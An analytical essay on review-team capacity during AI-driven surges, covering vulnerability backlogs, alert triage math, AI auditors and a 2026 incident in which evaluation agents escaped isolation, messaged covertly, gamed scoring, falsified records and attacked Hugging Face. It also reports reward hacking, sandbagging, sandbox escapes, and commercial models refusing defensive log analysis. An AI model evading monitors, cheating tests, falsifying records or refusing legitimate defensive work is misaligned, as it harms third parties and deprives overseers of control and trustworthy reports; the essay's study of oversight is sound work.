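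VulnCheck's researchers review code that people publish to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that they had reviewed more than 17,800 such items by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. That is about 40% more per day. AI-generated fakes have become common for well-known flaws, but the team most often rejects a submission because it contains no exploit code. The researchers therefore have both more real work and more junk to clear.

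This episode is the clearest record so far of what a jump in AI capability does to human reviewers. Several groups published counts throughout the year, the main cause is fairly well established, and work clearly piled up at the stages that depend on people. The episode also shows how quickly a surge can use up ordinary slack. Between January and August, disclosures grew by about 11% a month. If cases grew that fast at the example team, which starts with enough work for ten reviewers, a team of 12 would fall behind in less than two months and a team of 15 in less than four. Even 30 reviewers would keep up for only about ten months.

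### A backlog that began earlier

Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database had fallen behind before the surge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the database, and the analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Security teams around the world use this information to decide what to fix first. In February 2024 NIST cut back the work sharply, and thousands of records piled up without analysis. In March 2025 the agency said it was processing records at roughly its old pace again, but submissions had risen 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing.

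NIST had, in effect, planned to return to a normal workload that no longer existed. In April 2026, before most of the year's surge, it stopped trying to analyze every new record. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and to software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. Other records still appear in the database, but NIST may never analyze them. This is sensible triage for an agency that can't keep up, and it makes the official queue much easier to manage, but it shifts some of the work to software users. A hospital or small company that uses less prominent software now has to judge those flaws itself or pay someone else to do it.

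### Better alerts or more analysts

For everyday overload, the SOC studies support the conclusion that security teams need fewer false alarms more than they need extra analysts. The supercomputing center could not have hired 96 people to read its alerts, and it would have gained very little by doing so, because half of the alerts had harmless explanations that better records could have supplied.

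The same reasoning applies to the example team on an ordinary day. Suppose that three of its 60 cases an hour are real and take 30 minutes each, while the other 57 are false alarms that take about nine minutes each. That is enough work for the usual ten reviewers. If engineers improve the monitor to raise half as many false alarms, the load falls to less than six reviewers' worth. The team gains as much as it would from hiring four people, and the reviewers' job becomes less tedious.

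Now suppose an attack adds 60 real cases an hour, enough to keep 30 reviewers busy. Even if the monitor never raised a false alarm, the team would have work for more than 31 people and only 12 on shift. Reducing false alarms can't prevent a backlog when genuine cases surge, and the flaws reported in 2026 were largely genuine.

Better ranking can still help, because genuine cases are not equally urgent. If a security team could predict which 1.4% of flaws attackers would exploit, it could ignore nearly 99,000 of the year's 100,000 records. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that severity scores alone are not enough, and that teams should also consider evidence of exploitation, how exposed their own systems are and how much an attack would harm the business. This is good advice, but evidence of exploitation arrives only after attackers have started. Google's researchers also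 think that attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and quickly turn known flaws into working attacks, so a flaw that a team reasonably ranked low could become urgent within days.

Automation might eventually make checking and fixing flaws as easy as finding them, in which case the mismatch behind the 2026 surge would be temporary. The models that find flaws can also write and test fixes, and the number of fixes Microsoft released in October suggests that a rich company can already handle many in a month. For now, somebody still has to take responsibility for changing software that other people depend on, and most maintainers don't have Microsoft's resources.

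Better alerts can also create slack. With its improved monitor, the example team has 12 reviewers on shift but only enough work for six, so it could take on about a dozen more real cases an hour before falling behind. But a manager who sees six idle reviewers will be tempted to cut the team to seven or eight. That would save money on ordinary days but leave the company less able to handle a surge of real cases than it was before the monitor improved.

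## What the AI incidents of 2026 demanded of their investigators

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent tries to break into software through a known flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. These agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's scoring worked so they could fool it.

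The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, or more than 500 an hour. That is about nine times the rate at which the example team receives cases. No monitor passed them to a person at the time. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' part in the attack only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, and people then had to work out from the records what the agents had done.

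Investigators also had to clean up. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

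### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behavior. Two work for METR, an independent evaluator, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between late July and mid-August, and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

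The example team's 12 reviewers would need about 18 hours to review 1,300 cases at ten minutes each. But two million tokens of ordinary English is about 1.5 million words, which takes 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the transcripts averaged that length, reading them all once would take 130,000 hours, or more than 20 years for three people working full time. That average is a guess, but a planner who counted only cases would not account for transcript length at all.

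The messages were shorter, but there were about 63,000 of them, not counting files. At ten seconds each, they would take 175 hours to read. But the agents wrote in dense shorthand, full of code names and abbreviations, and it was hard to tell what a message meant without seeing what its author had been doing.

Finding the right transcripts also took time. During the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 and then another 200 or so, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the collection. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the collection held about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a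 simpler search, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them. They substantially rewrote their report after each return visit.

Outside investigators add to the work of the people they depend on. OpenAI's researchers had to collect datasets for the investigators and answer their questions while the company was still conducting its own investigation. Nine of the researchers spoke with the investigators at some length. After the first visit, the investigators proposed a fuller set of records, and OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantially longer. Both sides published their reports on August 26, more than six weeks after an attack that lasted less than a week.

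Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The researchers ran 12 sweeps over the full collection, each looking for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each sweep, the model read every transcript in pieces, listed the entries that best matched the behavior, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and looked up selected passages themselves.

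OpenAI gave them free API credits, which pay for access to its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. That is roughly $300 a transcript, far less than 100 hours of an expert's time would cost. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, processing them all once would take over an hour at the first rate and less than seven minutes at the last.

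The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, but the investigators' reading time had not grown tenfold. They had no time to read and use much of the output from three of the 12 sweeps, including one on how agents evaded security checks. The extra computing power had moved part of the backlog from the transcripts to the reports about them. A company that keeps computing power in reserve therefore also needs people who are free to read the output.

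### What the AI analysts got wrong

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were factual. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for deception found none of the cases in which agents had falsified parts of their own records. A later sweep led the investigators to at least 96 transcripts with such tampering, but it missed the agent that had set up the main message board.

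Errors of judgment may be harder to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behavior was, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

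Both opinions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is not very surprising that they leaned the same way. Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved, while an internal research model ran nearly all the others. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Sol tries to cheat on 12.6% of its tests. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their analysis agents lying, but are not confident they would have noticed. A company that calls up many automated reviewers in a surge may get less protection than it would expect from their number if they all run on one model, especially if that is the model under review.

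Spot checks were the obvious safeguard, but they were slow because someone had to read much of the surrounding transcript to judge whether a passage meant what an analysis agent said it meant. The agents' reports were also hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings.

Checks worked better where there was a known right answer. For example, the transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators and their agents estimated it from clues such as the clock readings that some agents had seen. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. Companies could use more of these checks, which take little effort, but the checks can't show whether an agent meant to deceive anyone.

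Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. But they judge that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading times support this judgment, since three people working six 12-hour days could have read about two transcripts of the assumed length in full. They would very likely have missed the falsified records, which turned up in only about 7% of transcripts.

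### When the tools refuse the work

Hugging Face's responders also had to analyze the attack, before they knew whose agents were behind it. The company says commercial AI models refused to analyze the attack logs, so the responders used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Attack logs are full of commands an attacker would use, so it's hard for a safety filter to distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's.

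OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues' analysis until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, a step they call crucial. They were working in OpenAI's offices at its invitation, so they could ask in person. A company attacked at night can get such an exception only if someone at its supplier is available and has the authority to grant it.

These models were an on-call reserve, and at first the reserve failed when called. It could also fail because suppliers limit how much a customer can process. A tenfold increase like the one OpenAI granted would be harder to get if many customers asked at once, as they might during an attack on widely used software. A company can arrange access in advance or keep an open-weight model ready to run. Running its own model also keeps sensitive logs within the company, but it requires suitable hardware and staff who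 have practised using it, and the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

### Warnings that people had already seen

A shortage of reviewers does little to explain why the attack went unnoticed. OpenAI already monitored some models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. But according to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents and was not running it on the ExploitGym evaluations. Even with more people to review the monitors' flags, OpenAI would have received none from the attack.

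OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI designed the new system knowing what had gone wrong, and a page helps only if somebody acts on it.

People had examined earlier warnings. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights on that server the day before, and they kept using them until their activity caused the server to fail on July 4. Responders discovered the takeover when they investigated the failure on July 5.

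It is unclear how busy the on-call staff were on June 27. A colleague with a free afternoon might have looked further and found the administrator accounts. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so some hacking probably seemed normal, and a second reviewer who shared that assumption might well have given the same advice. The alert looked like the many benign ones that security teams receive. The innocent explanation was partly correct, since the activity did come from a test, but the test had got out of control.

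OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and responders had seen an agent using one again in June. Even on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a security incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Different people at OpenAI had known parts of what happened for weeks, and hiring more reviewers would not by itself have combined what they knew.

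OpenAI could also have prevented much of the investigators' work. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not complete a task kept looking for ways around it. Testing the limits of a model's abilities requires some very hard tasks, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Removing those beforehand would probably have spared the investigators a large share of the 70,000 messages.

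But extending the monitors will create more work for reviewers. OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools and to page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. Staff would have to pause any activity they couldn't clear within 30 minutes. Reviewers will now also get cases from training and evaluation runs that used to produce none. Gaps in monitoring kept the queue shorter than it should have been before July, so OpenAI's old caseload is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs.

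### The backlog in September

After a serious incident, a company has to ask what else it has missed. OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs to study how severe the misbehavior in them had been. Fortune (2026) describes outside researchers who found traces of the agents on public websites, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, and that the authorities learned of it only in September.

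Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's sources said the incidents varied in severity, included failed attempts and had mostly caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from tests that resembled red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

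Companies run so many tests that even a low rate of misbehavior produces many cases. In one set of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. Mills reports that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and at that rate a million runs would contain 15,000 attempts. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because Anthropic's tests were adversarial and the model could not complete the task without escaping.

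Suppose the example team inherited 30,000 such episodes on top of its ordinary load. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. The 12 reviewers have only two people's time to spare, so the team would need about 104 days, working around the clock. If each episode took an hour, still very short by the standards of the Hugging Face transcripts, the backlog would last more than 20 months. Many episodes may be trivial, and the team could group similar ones and read a sample of each group. It would still need to find the few that mattered, which was already hard in a collection of 1,300.

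Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." Too few reviewers may be part of the reason, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests other causes, such as the time needed to find and reconstruct the relevant records. Outside help may also be limited. Anthropic has commissioned a third-party safety organization to examine its models' behavior, and if several companies want such help in the same month, they will compete for a small number of experts.

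During the same days, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In the first, in August, the company paused some of its frontier training and shifted resources toward safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The second, in September, also covered evaluations and any use of those models with tools. TechSpot links the September pause to the September 20 run in which an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot, and reports that the run lasted so long because an automatic shutdown failed.

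A pause gives reviewers time to catch up, because agents that aren't running produce no new cases. With none arriving, the example team could review the 30,000 ten-minute episodes in about 17 days instead of 104. OpenAI gave a different reason for its pause. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards and alignment improvements, so the pause doesn't prove that its reviewers were overwhelmed. A pause this broad could even slow a review if the reviewers rely on the paused models to read transcripts.

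People in the industry disagree about how long the extra work will last. Some at OpenAI see the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, because it involved an unreleased model in an unusual test, and they expect later incidents to be less severe as controls improve. Other AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behavior, since capable models keep finding routes nobody thought to block. If the optimists are right, the September backlog came from a temporary spike that borrowed staff could clear, but otherwise it was the start of a lasting increase in work.

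## Choosing how much slack to keep and in what form

A company has to decide how much spare review capacity to pay for before it knows when the next surge will come or how long it will last. A newspaper seller faces a simpler version of this problem. Copies left at the end of the day are wasted, but a seller who buys too few has to turn customers away. The standard solution, known as the newsvendor rule, is to keep adding copies until the next one is too unlikely to sell to be worth buying.

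For a review team, the rule is to keep adding reviewers until

chance of needing one more reviewer = cost of idleness ÷ (cost of idleness + cost of shortage).

If the chance is higher than this, the expected saving from another reviewer is larger than the expected cost of paying them to sit idle.

Say an idle reviewer on the example team's day shift costs $600 a day, and being one reviewer short leaves 48 cases undecided over eight hours. If 5% of those cases are real problems, and each costs the company $5,000 because nobody caught it in time, the shortage costs $12,000. Dividing $600 by the sum of the two costs, $12,600, gives 4.8%, so the company should have enough reviewers on shift for all but the busiest 4.8% of days, or up to about the 95th percentile of demand.

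Now suppose the company can pay trained people $60 a day to be available at short notice. An unused on-call reviewer costs a tenth as much, so the threshold falls to 0.5%, and on-call staff should cover demand up to about the 99.5th percentile. Paying them wages on the days they work hardly changes the result.

If arrivals triple on 2% of days, or about seven days a year, the team needs 30 reviewers on those days and has 12. Without extra people, shortages would cost an average of $4,320 a day. Keeping 18 more reviewers idle would cost about $10,600 a day, and keeping 18 on call would cost about $1,060. The surge therefore justifies an on-call reserve but not standing slack, because the 2% chance of needing the extra reviewers is above the 0.5% threshold for an on-call reserve but below the 4.8% threshold for standing slack.

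The reserve would also work well enough if it arrived quickly. If all 18 people started an hour into an eight-hour surge, the backlog would peak at 108 cases instead of 864, and the team would clear it within an hour of the surge ending instead of taking three days.

### When the odds or the losses are uncertain

The answer depends heavily on the cost of a shortage, which companies can only guess at.

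| Cost of a missing reviewer, per day | Standing slack pays if needed on more than | On-call reserve pays if needed on more than |
|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 33% of days | 4.8% of days |
| $12,000 | 4.8% of days | 0.5% of days |
| $120,000 | 0.5% of days | 0.05% of days |

Triage lowers this cost because the cases left waiting are the ones that look safest. If only 2% of those cases are real problems, a missing reviewer costs $4,800 and the threshold for an on-call reserve rises to 1.2% of days, so the reserve is still worth having if surges occur on 2% of days.

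A few extreme losses could have the opposite effect. If one real problem in a million cost the company $10 billion, the average cost of a problem would rise from $5,000 to $15,000, and the daily cost of a missing reviewer would rise to $36,000. The threshold for standing slack would then fall to 1.6%, so the same surge would justify keeping 18 more people on shift. But the example team sees about 26,000 real problems a year, so it would expect such a disaster only about once in 38 years. It could not tell from its own records whether the right average was $5,000 or $15,000.

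When losses are this extreme, following the rule eventually requires more reviewers than anyone could hire. It is then probably better to limit the damage a late review can cause, for instance by pausing agents when reviewers fall behind.

The odds of a surge are also hard to learn from experience. Even if surges happened on 0.8% of days, about one year in 20 would have none, so a company that has had a quiet year can't conclude that a reserve is a waste of money. It would take about 600 quiet days to rule out a surge rate as high as the 0.5% threshold with the same confidence, and by then the company would have changed its models several times.

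A planner deciding for a single day can average over the possible surge rates. If surges happen on either 0.2% or 6% of days and both rates seem equally likely, the average is 3.1%, which is high enough to justify an on-call reserve but not standing slack. The first surge makes the 6% rate much more likely and raises the average to 5.8%, which justifies standing slack too. A reserve is therefore a sensible start, because it is cheap and the company can add permanent staff once it has learned more.

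The size of a surge also matters. If arrivals triple on 1.6% of days and rise tenfold on another 0.4%, the rule still gives 30 reviewers, because having more than 30 would help on only 0.4% of days, just under the threshold for people on call. The company would knowingly be about 70 reviewers short on the worst day or two of the year, and should plan another way to handle those days.

A manager who can't put a price on a missed case could instead calculate how much a shortage would have to cost to justify the slack. Keeping an idle reviewer for a surge expected on 2% of days makes sense only if a shortage costs at least $29,400 per reviewer per day. For a reviewer on a $60 retainer, the threshold is $2,940. Judging whether the true cost is above or below these amounts may be easier than estimating it directly.

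### People on shift and people on call

Slack can take several forms. The costs below are illustrative, and for people they are per seat on a quiet day.

| Form of slack | How soon it helps | Cost on a quiet day | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing slack | At once | $600, less the value of other work done | Routine work absorbs it |
| Cross-trained staff | Within hours | About $20 for training | Their own teams need them in the same emergency |
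| Paid retainers | Within an hour or so | $60 | People are unavailable or out of practice |
| Team shared by five firms | Within hours | $12 | Several firms need it at once |
| Automated reviewers | Within minutes | Little until used | They refuse the work, or miss the same things as the monitor |

Standing slack becomes much cheaper if reviewers spend quiet hours on useful work they can drop when a surge arrives. They could re-examine dismissed flags, write up difficult cases or label examples for the monitor. If this work is worth $450 a day to the company, the net cost of slack is only $150 a day, and the threshold falls from 4.8% to 1.2%. Standing slack would then be justified for a surge that occurs on 2% of days.

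*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) models a US Army security operations center that has a reserve of this kind. Its analysts normally keep 20% of their time for reports and training. In a surge, the center uses that time first, then managers, and finally on-call analysts. On a team of 12 reviewers, 20% of everyone's time equals the time of 2.4 reviewers, and it comes from people who are already at their desks with the right permissions.

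The Army center needs a reserve because its regular analysts can inspect 1,920 alerts an hour and about 1,919 arrive. In the model, it can add up to ten analysts in any hour, which would more than double its inspection rate, but it is limited to 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks. That is enough for 12 hours with all ten extra analysts and adds about 4.5% to regular capacity. A reserve of the same relative size would give the example team 180 extra reviewer-hours every two weeks, enough to fill the 18 missing seats for one eight-hour surge. The center's first inspections take only about 15 seconds each, so a new analyst can probably become useful sooner than a new reviewer of long agent transcripts.

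*Dynamic Scheduling of Cybersecurity Analysts for Minimizing Risk Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesan, Jajodia and colleagues, 2016) tested whether on-call analysts are worth scheduling. It compared a model with a fixed staff, based on the average number of alerts per day, with one that added on-call analysts to a fixed staff when forecasts of alerts showed a need for them. Adding on-call analysts lowered the risk, defined as the percentage of significant alerts that no analyst examines thoroughly, and made it more even from day to day.

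This is decent evidence for combining permanent and on-call staff, although the comparison slightly favored the combination because the fixed staff had no forecasts to work from. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of the extra analysts from the benefit of knowing when to expect trouble. A company can roughly forecast a surge after its own model release, but it won't get advance notice of an attack.

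Scheduling is no longer much of an obstacle. *A Two-Stage Stochastic Program for Multi-shift, Multi-analyst, Workforce Optimization* (Altner, Rojas and Servi, 2016) describes a program that plans staffing for a security team with three shifts a day, three types of analyst and several on-call options. The program sets the regular staff while demand is still uncertain, then selects whom to call in once demand is known. In three minutes, it found schedules within 6% of the best possible result in 99% of more than 150 test cases. A company would probably find it harder to supply believable surge scenarios than to run the program.

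Another option is to hire vetted analysts by the hour. Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2020), in *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center*, describe a large pool of analysts who differ in speed, accuracy and price. Based on conversations with security center operators, they assume a discount of 10% for hiring someone for more than four hours and 15% for eight hours or more. They limit each analyst to 12 hours because quality would suffer beyond that. Their method chooses analysts in less than a second on average, at a cost within 1% of the exact solution, which can take days to compute.

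Under the 12-hour limit, a surge that lasts several days needs at least two people for every extra seat. Filling 18 seats therefore takes 36 people, and more if they are to get days off. The vetting also has to happen in advance, because an outside analyst who still needs a background check and a confidentiality agreement before opening transcripts can't help much in an eight-hour spike.

Cross-trained employees avoid that delay. If each spends two days a quarter practising review, the training costs about $20 per working day, far less than standing slack. But the company loses their usual work when it calls them in, and it may need them elsewhere during a serious incident. Engineers who know the agents well enough to review their transcripts would probably also have to repair the sandbox. I would count cross-trained employees' full review capacity when planning for a surge after a planned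 release, but much less of it for an attack on the company's own systems.

Firms can also share a reserve. *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, by Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, studies a version of this within large organizations, which often have several security centers with separate staffs. When one center's load rises, others can take some of its alerts. Independent companies could share a reserve by paying for a common team, which would save money for the same reason pooling reviewers does.

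If five companies each need 18 extra reviewers on 2% of days, and their surges are independent, two or more surges coincide on only 0.4% of days. One shared team of 18 would therefore serve all five companies nearly as well as five separate teams, and each company would pay $216 a day instead of $1,080.

If one cause creates surges at all five companies at once, they need 90 people and have 18. Each gets three or four, which is no more than its $216 would have bought separately. The companies haven't lost money by sharing, but each may have planned as though it had 18 people and cut its own staff accordingly. AI companies have good reason to expect common causes. Their customers use the same software, attackers reuse methods that work, and the discovery of a new kind of misbehavior can lead every developer to recheck its old transcripts. Sharing works much better for surges that follow a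 company's own releases, since developers rarely release models on the same day. The companies would still have to let a rival's reviewers, or at least a common contractor, read confidential transcripts.

### How much work an automated reviewer has to save

Automated reviewers are the only form of slack that a company could expand a hundredfold in an afternoon. Whether they relieve an overloaded team depends on how much human time they leave behind. *Queue & AI* gives two conditions. First, the human time spent on each AI-handled case, including checking and any later correction, has to be lower than the time a person would need to do the whole job. Second, enough of the cases have to go through the AI system. The smallest sufficient share is

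(λτ_H − C) / [λ(τ_H − τ_A)],

where λ is the number of cases per hour, τ_H is the human time per case without AI, τ_A is the human time per case with it, and C is the reviewer time available per hour. The top of the fraction is the excess work, and the bottom is the work saved if every case goes through AI. If the share comes out at 100% or more, AI can't stabilize the queue.

In the surge to 180 cases an hour, manual review would take 1,800 minutes an hour, and 12 reviewers supply 720. Suppose an AI system investigates each case and a person spends two minutes checking its verdict. Suppose also that a mistake gets past the check in 5% of cases and takes 20 minutes to fix later, which adds an average of one minute per case. Each case then takes three minutes of human time instead of ten. Sending every case through the AI system would save 1,260 minutes an hour, and the team is 1,080 minutes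 short, so it has to send more than 86% of its cases through the system to keep up.

Cutting human time per case from ten minutes to three leaves less room for error than it seems to. If mistakes get through in 10% of cases instead of 5%, human time rises to four minutes per case. The 12 reviewers are then fully occupied even if every case goes through AI, and the backlog never clears.

A company could also easily believe it meets the conditions when it doesn't. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that measuring only one team understates the burden of an AI system whose mistakes create work elsewhere. Since wrongly dismissed flags rarely come back to reviewers, a careless automated reviewer would appear to save more time than a careful one.

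Meeting the conditions stops the queue from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee short waits, since occasional rework can lengthen them even when average handling time falls. Bartolucci and Vivo show how much variability a team can tolerate. AI shortens the mean wait only if

(1 + c_A²) / (1 + c_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A) / (1 − ρ_H),

where c_A² and c_H² measure how much handling times vary with and without AI, and ρ_A and ρ_H are the corresponding utilizations.

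If the tool cuts handling time only from ten minutes to nine, the variability term on the left can rise by up to 85% before waits lengthen for a team at 83% utilization, but only by about 36% for a team at 50%. A tool with modest savings is therefore more likely to lengthen waits on a team that has plenty of slack. If the tool cuts handling time to three minutes, the term could rise fiftyfold for the busier team, so variability hardly matters.

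In the same model, if all cases are alike, waits are shortest when either every case goes through AI or none do. The better choice can depend on the arrival rate, so a company might review by hand on ordinary days and switch to AI assistance in a surge. The manual work would also keep its reviewers in practice. But real cases differ, so it may make more sense to always give the AI system the routine ones and leave unusual ones to people.

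### When an AI judge helps

In Lin and Zhang's model, an AI judge sends poor work back to the agents and passes the rest to people, who make the final decision. A company should use the judge heavily when people are scarce and less when agents are scarce. If the judge itself is overloaded, the company should run the judge at full capacity and send the remaining work straight to people. If there are plenty of human reviewers, the company should skip the judge.

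Suppose 30 of every 100 pieces of work are faulty, and the judge rejects 24 of these along with 7 of the 70 good ones. If redone work is faulty equally often and human reviewers make no mistakes, they now review about 1.1 pieces for each one they approve, down from 1.4, but the agents do 11% more work per approved piece. This is worthwhile during a surge in demand for human review, as long as the company can afford the extra computing.

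Scarcity also affects which kind of judge is best. A strict judge lets little bad work through but rejects a lot of good work, while a lenient one does the reverse. Lin and Zhang find that tasks with strict judges should get priority when people are scarce, and tasks with lenient judges should get priority when agents are scarce. A company that tuned its judge during a quiet week might need to change both the judge's settings and how it uses the judge when a surge begins.

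Lin and Zhang's model fits approval of finished work better than monitoring. The judge in the model never gives final approval, so its mistakes only waste time. In monitoring, most flagged cases are harmless, and an automated reviewer saves people time mainly by dismissing such cases. But a wrong dismissal ends the scrutiny of a case that may be dangerous. Lin and Zhang also maximize the amount of work that gets through review, which is the wrong goal if one missed case can do more harm than a month of delays.

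### What AI auditors catch

Experiments can measure how often automated reviewers dismiss the wrong case. METR (2025) published a set of agent transcripts that people had checked for misbehavior, and tested AI monitors on it. When the monitors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, the best caught around 80% to 90% of the bad ones. METR concluded that such monitors can be useful if people have time to review some false alarms, but that the monitors need to improve for cases where a company can accept very few.

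*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated these tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (an agent cheating on its task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). In one case they all caught, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work to always give itself full marks, and had explained the plan in its reasoning. The auditors missed some less obvious cases.

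False alarms are the main difficulty for a review team. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That would mean 40% of flags are correct, which is far better than most security teams get. But the ratio depends on how common misbehavior is. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. If 2% of sessions were bad, and an auditor caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about 27% of its flags would be correct. If one session in a thousand were bad, less than 2% of its flags would be correct.

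An auditor with a 5% false alarm rate could not replace the example team's monitor. If it read all 60,000 transcripts an hour, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, enough work for 500 reviewers. But it could be very useful as a second stage that reads only what the monitor has flagged. In the surge to 180 flagged cases an hour, about nine are real problems and 171 are harmless. The harmless ones have already set off one monitor, so suppose the auditor wrongly keeps 30% of them instead of 5%. If it also keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about 59 cases an hour, almost exactly their ordinary load.

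The best argument for using automated reviewers as slack is that even a fairly mediocre auditor can absorb a threefold surge without the company having to call in 18 people. However, the auditor would dismiss about one real problem every hour. Twelve reviewers would have time to re-read about a tenth of the dismissed cases, which should be enough to estimate how often the auditor is wrong, but they would find few of the individual mistakes.

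Hall and Thompson similarly consider the auditors they tested unsuitable where a company needs to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is. Such an estimate would help in the first hour of a surge, when managers need to know whether they have a faulty monitor or a real attack.

In Hall and Thompson's study, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 also refused to audit the logs. Hall and Thompson think different wording might have avoided the refusals, but they kept the prompt close to METR's original so that the results would be comparable. A company could change the wording during an emergency, but it would be better to discover the refusal beforehand. The company also needs people to read what the AI auditors write, as METR's experience with the Hugging Face transcripts showed.

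Auditors could become cheaper and raise fewer false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviors. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. In early attempts, the small model learned to get its reward by making up alarming findings. Rosu and Wang had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms low, and in the best version these made up half of the training. The task differs from reading live transcripts, but an auditor trained only on bad cases would probably raise too many false alarms there too.

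### When the surge weakens the reviewer

Automated reviewers might fail just when a capability jump makes them necessary. A stronger model may misbehave in ways that no auditor has seen, hide its intentions better or do work that an older auditor can't follow. Suppose the jump that triples the example team's cases also cuts the auditor's catch rate from 90% to 70% and raises its false alarm rate from 30% to 50%. People then receive about 92 cases an hour, enough work for more than 15 reviewers, so the team of 12 falls behind again. The auditor also dismisses nearly three real problems an hour instead of one.

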